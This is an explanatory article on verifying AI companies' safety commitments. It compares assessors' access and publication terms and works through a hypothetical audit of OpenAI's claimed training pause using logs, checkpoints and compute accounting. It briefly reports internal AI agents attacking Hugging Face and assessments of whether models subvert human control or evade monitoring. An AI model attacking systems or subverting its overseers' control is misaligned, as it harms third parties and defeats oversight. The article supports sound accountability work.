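| Assessor | Scope | Duration | Data | Staff contact | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether their reasoning would give them away | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; for others, Apollo must involve OpenAI first | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
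| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a broader look at monitoring is still under negotiation | Not reported | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not reported | Not reported |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, many transcripts and safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Transluce controls the report; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
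| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs, and improving alignment | Not reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not reported | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Goodfire's job looks more like consulting than verification. Its work could well make OpenAI's models safer, but its main readers will be the people whose work it examines.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most worrying restriction in Transluce's terms. Promises about internal use are mostly about these models, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on one. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal-only model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the unredacted findings, but it couldn't tell the public.

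Transluce also negotiated the best term in any of the agreements. It can request more access during its work, and although OpenAI decides whether to grant it, Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A single refusal may not mean much, but if OpenAI refused five requests, all about the same training run, readers would know where to be suspicious. Every verifier should ask for this term, which would place almost no burden on an honest company.

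Disagreements go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. This is better than having no way to raise complaints, but every stage is within OpenAI's own governance.

### Findings that start with a conversation

Under an unusual rule, Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

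Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that the monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo can look for a gap in the monitoring records and, if it finds one, report the gap from those records. If the records are unclear, Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm the outage. If OpenAI won't, the published report might state that Apollo asked about the monitoring system's coverage and OpenAI declined to attest, which would leave readers to guess whether the monitor had been off.

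Part of this rule is good practice, since financial auditors can't rely on employees' answers alone either. A verifier should treat a remark over lunch as a lead and look for records to check it against.

Conversations with engineers are most valuable when there is no record of what they describe. But if the verifier needs the company to attest to what an engineer said, the company can keep the finding from the public by not responding. The request can also expose the engineer who talked. Verifiers could reduce this risk by waiting several weeks after the conversations, then sending their questions in batches mixed with questions they already know the answers to. The agreement should also set a deadline, such as ten working days, after which silence counts as a refusal.

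The rule matters more because OpenAI also controls who can talk freely. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. After the dismissals in the autumn, an engineer with something awkward to say is unlikely to contact them under that condition. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and have a process for getting statements from the company about things they learn informally.

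### How far this is from "employee-like access"

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to the employee-like access Sam Altman pledged. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and none can read Slack, where staff message each other.

Mother Jones reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams, and that it can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but these points come from the announcements themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's first assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR wrote in October that independent experimenters would ideally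 have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which were chosen because they matter most for the claims under assessment. That seems true, since raw reasoning and unreleased checkpoints are more than most evaluators have ever seen. A six-week pilot is also a sensible way for two organisations to test whether they can work together, but this arrangement still isn't what Altman promised.

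For anyone checking commitments, the bigger gap is the scope of the assessments. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and the table supports this. Apollo will examine whether models tried to subvert control during internal use, but not whether staff reviewed alerts when OpenAI said they would. The follow-up that Transluce and OpenAI plan for early 2027 would come closer, because it includes how test results affect decisions to release a model. All four assessors could publish favorable reports in the spring without showing whether OpenAI had kept its promises on testing dates, access to model weights or reviews of alerts.

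A verifier of commitments could do without most of the checkpoints and training data, but would find the company's Slack messages very useful because people often make and explain decisions there. These messages are also the hardest material for a company to share, because a single channel can mix training secrets, legal questions and details of an employee's medical leave.

Under managed access, the verifier could pick the channel where staff discuss alerts and read two weeks of messages chosen at random. A company lawyer could black out unrelated passages, leaving each gap visible with a reason beside it. If the reasons looked doubtful, a third party whom both sides trust could read a random tenth of the hidden passages. The verifier would see much less than an employee does, but probably enough to find out who switched off a monitor and why.

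### Who controls the text

In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking a good deal of control in private negotiations. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies still wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

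Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides get to know each other. For readers, though, approval is riskier with new evaluators, who have the least reputation and most need readers to believe that they wrote their own reports. If the policy covers Accenture's evaluators, Anthropic can approve the first report on whether it keeps its own commitments.

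OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve full reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

OpenAI's control over what verifiers publish depends on what counts as confidential. A contract that Reuters saw bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information". Almost everything a verifier learns inside a company is non-public, including the fact that the company broke a commitment. A company that defines confidentiality broadly and makes the final decision on redactions can therefore control the report without a right to approve it. Apollo's terms are better in that OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but a company can nearly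 always find another reason.

Under a contract, the verifier could always publish the basic counts and whether the company kept the promise, broke it or left too few records to tell. The company could ask her to withhold the underlying evidence. A count such as "staff reviewed nine of 200 serious alerts late" reveals no trade secret. If a finding would help attackers, for example because it describes a hole in the monitoring, delaying publication is better than deleting the finding. Security researchers commonly give companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the same limit would work here.

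### METR's three reports

METR published three reports in 2026 under different terms. The *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, used non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. It sent them a courtesy draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

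In June, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement. A note by METR (2026) discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. The freedom METR had won in May applied only to that earlier project.

For the August report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI redacted non-public information. METR and Redwood Research also edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Changes of emphasis and tone are hard for readers to judge. Moving a sentence from the summary to page 30, for example, can make it much less alarming without changing any of its facts.

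METR publishes a short statement about redactions. In the May report, it states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. This is much more useful than silence because readers can't see the redacted passages. METR has read them and is risking its reputation by claiming that they wouldn't change its conclusions.

Still, METR decides what counts as important, and admits that this is subjective. Companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and the statement doesn't mention them because the conclusions held without them. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. A verifier could easily add a count of redactions by topic, such as "the company removed 14 passages: nine about training methods, four about security and one about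 a named employee". If the company had removed 60 passages, all from the chapter on monitoring, readers would know to be wary of that chapter.

The May report had a bigger weakness, which no redaction statement could fix. Before a company approved any of its non-public information for the report, it could leave the project without any announcement. This probably helped METR recruit four competitors for a first attempt. But a company with an alarming private report had the most reason to leave, so the companies that stayed may look better than the industry as a whole. A reader who notices that a company is missing can't tell whether it never joined or left after seeing its results. METR could fix this next time by publishing the list of participants on the first day.

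## Reaching a finding: a claimed training pause as a worked case

Most readers of a verifier's report will remember only the finding, so its wording has to match the evidence closely.

### Four possible findings

Suppose a company promised that two named executives would approve every new model in writing before anyone used it, and that it put twelve models into use last year. The verifier could reach any of four findings:

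- **Kept.** She finds both signatures for all twelve models, each dated before first use.
- **Breached.** Staff started using one model on a Tuesday, and the second executive signed on the Thursday.
- **Not verifiable.** The executives say they approved one model in a chat, but the company's software deleted the chat a day later.
- **Scope too limited to say.** The company showed her the records for eight public models, but not for the four that only its staff used.

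The reader gets no answer when a claim is outside the verifier's scope or when it is not verifiable, but the two cases need different remedies. More access would settle the question of the four internal models, which is outside the scope, but it would not recover a deleted chat.

A verifier needs much less evidence to find a breach than to find compliance. One late signature proves a breach whatever the other records contain, but the verifier needs all twelve sets of signatures to report that the company complied. A verifier with poor access can therefore sometimes report a breach, but rarely compliance.

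If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to make "adverse inferences". International Standard on Auditing 705, which they cite, is milder. Under it, an auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies her opinion or declines to give one, and gives an adverse opinion only when the evidence shows that the accounts are wrong. The milder rule seems better here too, because a company might refuse for a bad reason and still have kept its promise. But the finding should include the refusal in the same sentence: "We cannot say whether the company kept this promise, because it refused to show us the records of four models."

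### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish two degrees of confidence. A review of a company's half-year figures gives limited assurance. The accountant mostly questions managers and looks for numbers that seem odd, then reports that nothing came to her attention to suggest the figures are wrong. A full audit gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. She also tests records and gets confirmation from outsiders such as banks, then states that in her opinion the accounts are fair.

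An accountant who had hardly looked could still truthfully write "nothing came to our attention." A finding with limited assurance is therefore only as reliable as the work behind it, and a verifier who gives one should list what she did.

Brundage and colleagues extend this idea to AI companies with their four AI Assurance Levels. The table lists the access each level needs, the deception it should withstand, and their rough estimate of its cost.

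| Level | Time and cost | Main access | Deception it should catch | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Questions to several versions of a model, some internal documents, the company's own statements | None that is deliberate; only glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, records of computing power, decision records, staff interviews | Cherry-picked test results; practice that differs from policy in the areas examined | Long-running concealment and undisclosed training runs |
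| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, detailed logs, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring tools, or several parties colluding |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

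The levels combine access, time and the auditor's independence in one number. A verifier may have deep access to one training run and none to the rest of the company, so it makes more sense to give each claim its own level than to give one level to the whole report. Otherwise readers may mistake a true finding about the best-behaved system for a finding about the company, an error Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness.

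Checking that something did not happen requires the most access. A company that says it stopped training is claiming that no undisclosed run took place, and auditors at level 2 can't detect such runs. Auditors at level 3 could detect the major ones, but Brundage and colleagues thought in January 2026 that level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a verifier can narrow the claim, for example from "the company trained nothing" to "these four models did not change".

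### How METR worded its reviews of Anthropic

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely.

METR published a review of this section in October. Its authors, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, open by stating the terms they worked under:

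- They based the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and call it "relatively lightweight".
- Anthropic engaged them before it announced employee-like access for METR, so they didn't have that access.
- Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review.
- Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but did not change their conclusions.

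From these statements, a reader can tell which questions the review could answer. Reviewers with only the report can judge whether the eight claims support its conclusion, but they can't check whether Anthropic's internal monitoring works as the appendix describes. Brundage and colleagues would presumably place the review below their lowest level, because that level includes tests of the model itself.

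Two weeks later, METR published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers analysed internal data that Anthropic had provided over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR responded by publishing a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table lets readers see which parts of the argument depend on evidence they can't check.

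The October review probably had no redactions because its reviewers had less confidential information to reveal, not because it was more open than the other review.

On the same day in November, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but said it was "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The threshold question matters more to a verifier, because frameworks attach duties to thresholds. Calling a crossing "plausible" is well short of finding that it happened, so a verifier would have to list that question as open.

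METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the corresponding section of the February report, contains a different kind of finding: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This concerns Anthropic's argument, and the risk could still have been low. METR also tied its opinion to a particular version of the document. In a summary of the review, METR (2026) promised a further one if Anthropic's updated public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions.

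Under its new terms with Anthropic, METR should be able to publish more of the evidence behind its findings in later reviews. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware and office space, and that METR can publish assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

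### What OpenAI said about its pause

OpenAI's claim that it paused training in the summer of 2026 is a useful example because it is short and contains a number. The rest of this section works through a hypothetical audit of that claim. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes no review of the pause, and none of the four agreements OpenAI signed in November appears to cover it.

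Cotra also has doubts about verifying "pacing commitments" (promises to slow AI development), but a pause that has already ended should be among the easiest to check.

OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" and had paused "reinforcement learning (RL) training on our latest models intended for deployment" for two weeks. It added, "Our largest planned frontier RL run remains on hold". OpenAI also posted a shorter version on X, which the forum comment *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* reproduces. In that version, OpenAI wrote that it had "temporarily paused" RL training on the same models for the same two weeks.

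Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it put its largest planned "runs" (plural) on hold. If OpenAI held back only one run, a second large run would not contradict its statement. The verifier should save a dated copy of the original post and work from that.

OpenAI's statement leaves several things open:

- **Dates.** OpenAI doesn't give the first or last day of the pause.
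- **Models.** It doesn't list its "latest models", and "intended for deployment" excludes models that only its staff use, such as the one that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.
- **Kind of training.** The pause covered only reinforcement learning, so OpenAI could have continued to train the same models in other ways.
- **Meaning of "pause".** OpenAI may have stopped runs that were under way, or only held back from starting new ones.
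- **Small runs.** OpenAI continued "smaller-scale training and evaluations" while the largest run was on hold, but it doesn't specify their size or whether they involved the paused models.
- **Place.** It isn't clear whether the pause covered work that partners did for OpenAI on their own computers.

Anthropic's account of its own pause would be harder to check. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for "several weeks", which does not give an exact length.

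A verifier could also confuse the two-week pause with other stoppages at OpenAI that summer. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume case by case. It slowed down Astra on 7 August because of the model's cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Many Astra workloads were still waiting for more secure systems on 18 August. If the logs show 5,000 idle chips in early August, the verifier has to find out which of these decisions idled them.

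Once the verifier and OpenAI had agreed on the dates and a list of models, a checkable version of the claim might read: "From the start of day 1 to the end of day 14, nobody used reinforcement learning to update the weights of any listed model on any AI chip that OpenAI owns or rents." Because the claim describes the past, the verifier would find it true or false rather than kept or breached.

### The evidence to request, in order

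The verifier would first ask OpenAI to preserve all the relevant records and send her their cryptographic fingerprints. She would then request:

1. **Job-scheduler logs.** The scheduler is the software that assigns accelerators to jobs. She needs every job from two weeks before the pause to two weeks after it, because reinforcement learning on the listed models should disappear on day 1 and return after day 14. Labels prove little, so she would also read the code of a random sample of jobs labelled "evaluation".
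2. **Saved model versions.** Training changes the weights and evaluation doesn't, so a listed model should have the same weights on day 14 as on day 1.
3. **Accelerator use.** Each machine can record how hard its chips are working. If the chips were busy at a time when the scheduler had given them no job, somebody may have gone around the scheduler.
4. **Supplier records.** The cloud providers' own figures for what OpenAI used would reveal accelerators missing from its list.
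5. **Interviews.** She would ask the engineers who ran the paused training what they worked on during those two weeks, and who told them to stop and start again.

The saved versions are probably the best evidence for this claim. Suppose a run normally completes 1,000 training steps a day and had reached step 30,000 when the pause began. A version saved one day after the pause ended should be at about step 31,000. If it is at step 44,000, someone has done 13 days of training that the pause should have prevented. OpenAI could also have trained a copy under a different name, so the verifier should check whether any model OpenAI released later descends from a version saved during the pause.

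OpenAI's new monitoring system might provide another list of runs to compare with the scheduler's. The company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system's first stage checks every token the model generates, so a monitored training run should leave traces in its records even if someone gave the job a misleading label. But OpenAI was still extending the system during the pause, so a run's absence from those weeks' records would be only weak evidence that it didn't happen.

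### What 672,000 missing hours could hide

The figures in this example are invented, and OpenAI's real ones may be very different. Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators. Over 14 days they provide 100,000 × 24 × 14 = 33.6 million accelerator-hours. The verifier matches 98% of these hours to jobs, repairs or recorded idle time, leaving 672,000 accelerator-hours (2%) unaccounted for.

Whether this gap matters depends on how much compute a meaningful training run needs, and there is no agreed figure. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 accelerator-hours to turn an existing model into R1, its reasoning model, mostly through reinforcement learning. The existing model had taken about 2.8 million hours, and Meta reported about 31 million for its largest Llama 3.1 model. The gap would therefore be enough to do R1's training more than four times, but it is only about a quarter of what the existing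 model needed and 2% of what Llama needed.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer chips do more work in an hour, which makes the gap more worrying, but the largest reinforcement learning runs have also grown a great deal. If the paused run normally used 30,000 accelerators, 672,000 hours would cover only about 22 hours of it. The company could not have secretly continued the run at full scale for two weeks, but it could have done a smaller run that was still useful.

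The pattern of the missing hours matters as much as the total. If the same 2,000 accelerators are missing from the records for the whole fortnight, the verifier should ask to see those accelerators, because a training run needs many linked accelerators for a long time. If all 100,000 are missing for the same seven hours, the logging system probably failed. If the gaps are short and scattered over thousands of machines, they are probably crashes and restarts, which happen in any fleet of this size.

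Before she sees the records, the verifier should decide how large a gap she will accept. To rule out a hidden run the size of R1's, she would have to account for about 99.6% of the hours. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of tracking "compute accounting" and consider it technically challenging. They expect auditors at the lower levels to take companies' claims about computing power on trust.

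### Three findings on the same claim

With weak access, the verifier has OpenAI's post, a signed statement and an hour with a manager. Her finding might read:

> We cannot say whether the claim is true, because the scope of our work was too limited. OpenAI confirmed the pause in writing, but we saw no logs, saved model versions or supplier records.

The public knows even less than this verifier would. The finding doesn't count against OpenAI, but a persuasive manager shouldn't improve it either.

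With middling access, roughly level 2, she has the scheduler logs for OpenAI's own clusters, the saved versions of four listed models and interviews with twelve engineers she chose. In the invented example, she also has the 2% gap. She could then give limited assurance:

> Nothing came to our attention to suggest that OpenAI trained the four listed models by reinforcement learning between day 1 and day 14. Each model resumed from the last version saved before the pause. We did not examine any other models or any accelerators run by partners, and we could not account for 672,000 accelerator-hours.

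This would be a useful finding, but OpenAI might quote only its first sentence. The agreement should require the company to publish the whole paragraph if it publishes any of it.

With strong access, close to level 3, the verifier can open any job, compare the logs with copies that an outsider has held since before the pause, and get figures directly from every supplier. Suppose repair records explain 640,000 of the missing hours, and she had decided beforehand to accept a gap of up to 100,000. She could then give reasonable assurance:

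> In our opinion the claim is true. We accounted for 99.9% of accelerator-hours. The remaining 32,000 hours are below the limit we set in advance.

Even this finding leaves room for a very small run, or for a deception that involved the suppliers as well as OpenAI.

Better access could also produce the opposite result. On day 9 the verifier might find a job labelled "evaluation" that saved a new version of a listed model after 31 hours of reinforcement learning. She would have to report that the claim was false for that model, and give the number of hours so that readers could see how serious the breach was. If an engineer had started the job by mistake and a manager had stopped it as soon as he noticed, the report should include that, but the finding would stay the same.

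METR may soon be able to check OpenAI's separate statement that its largest run was on hold. METR's November agreement gives it saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If this is the run that OpenAI said was on hold in August, the dates on those versions would show whether anyone was training it at the time.
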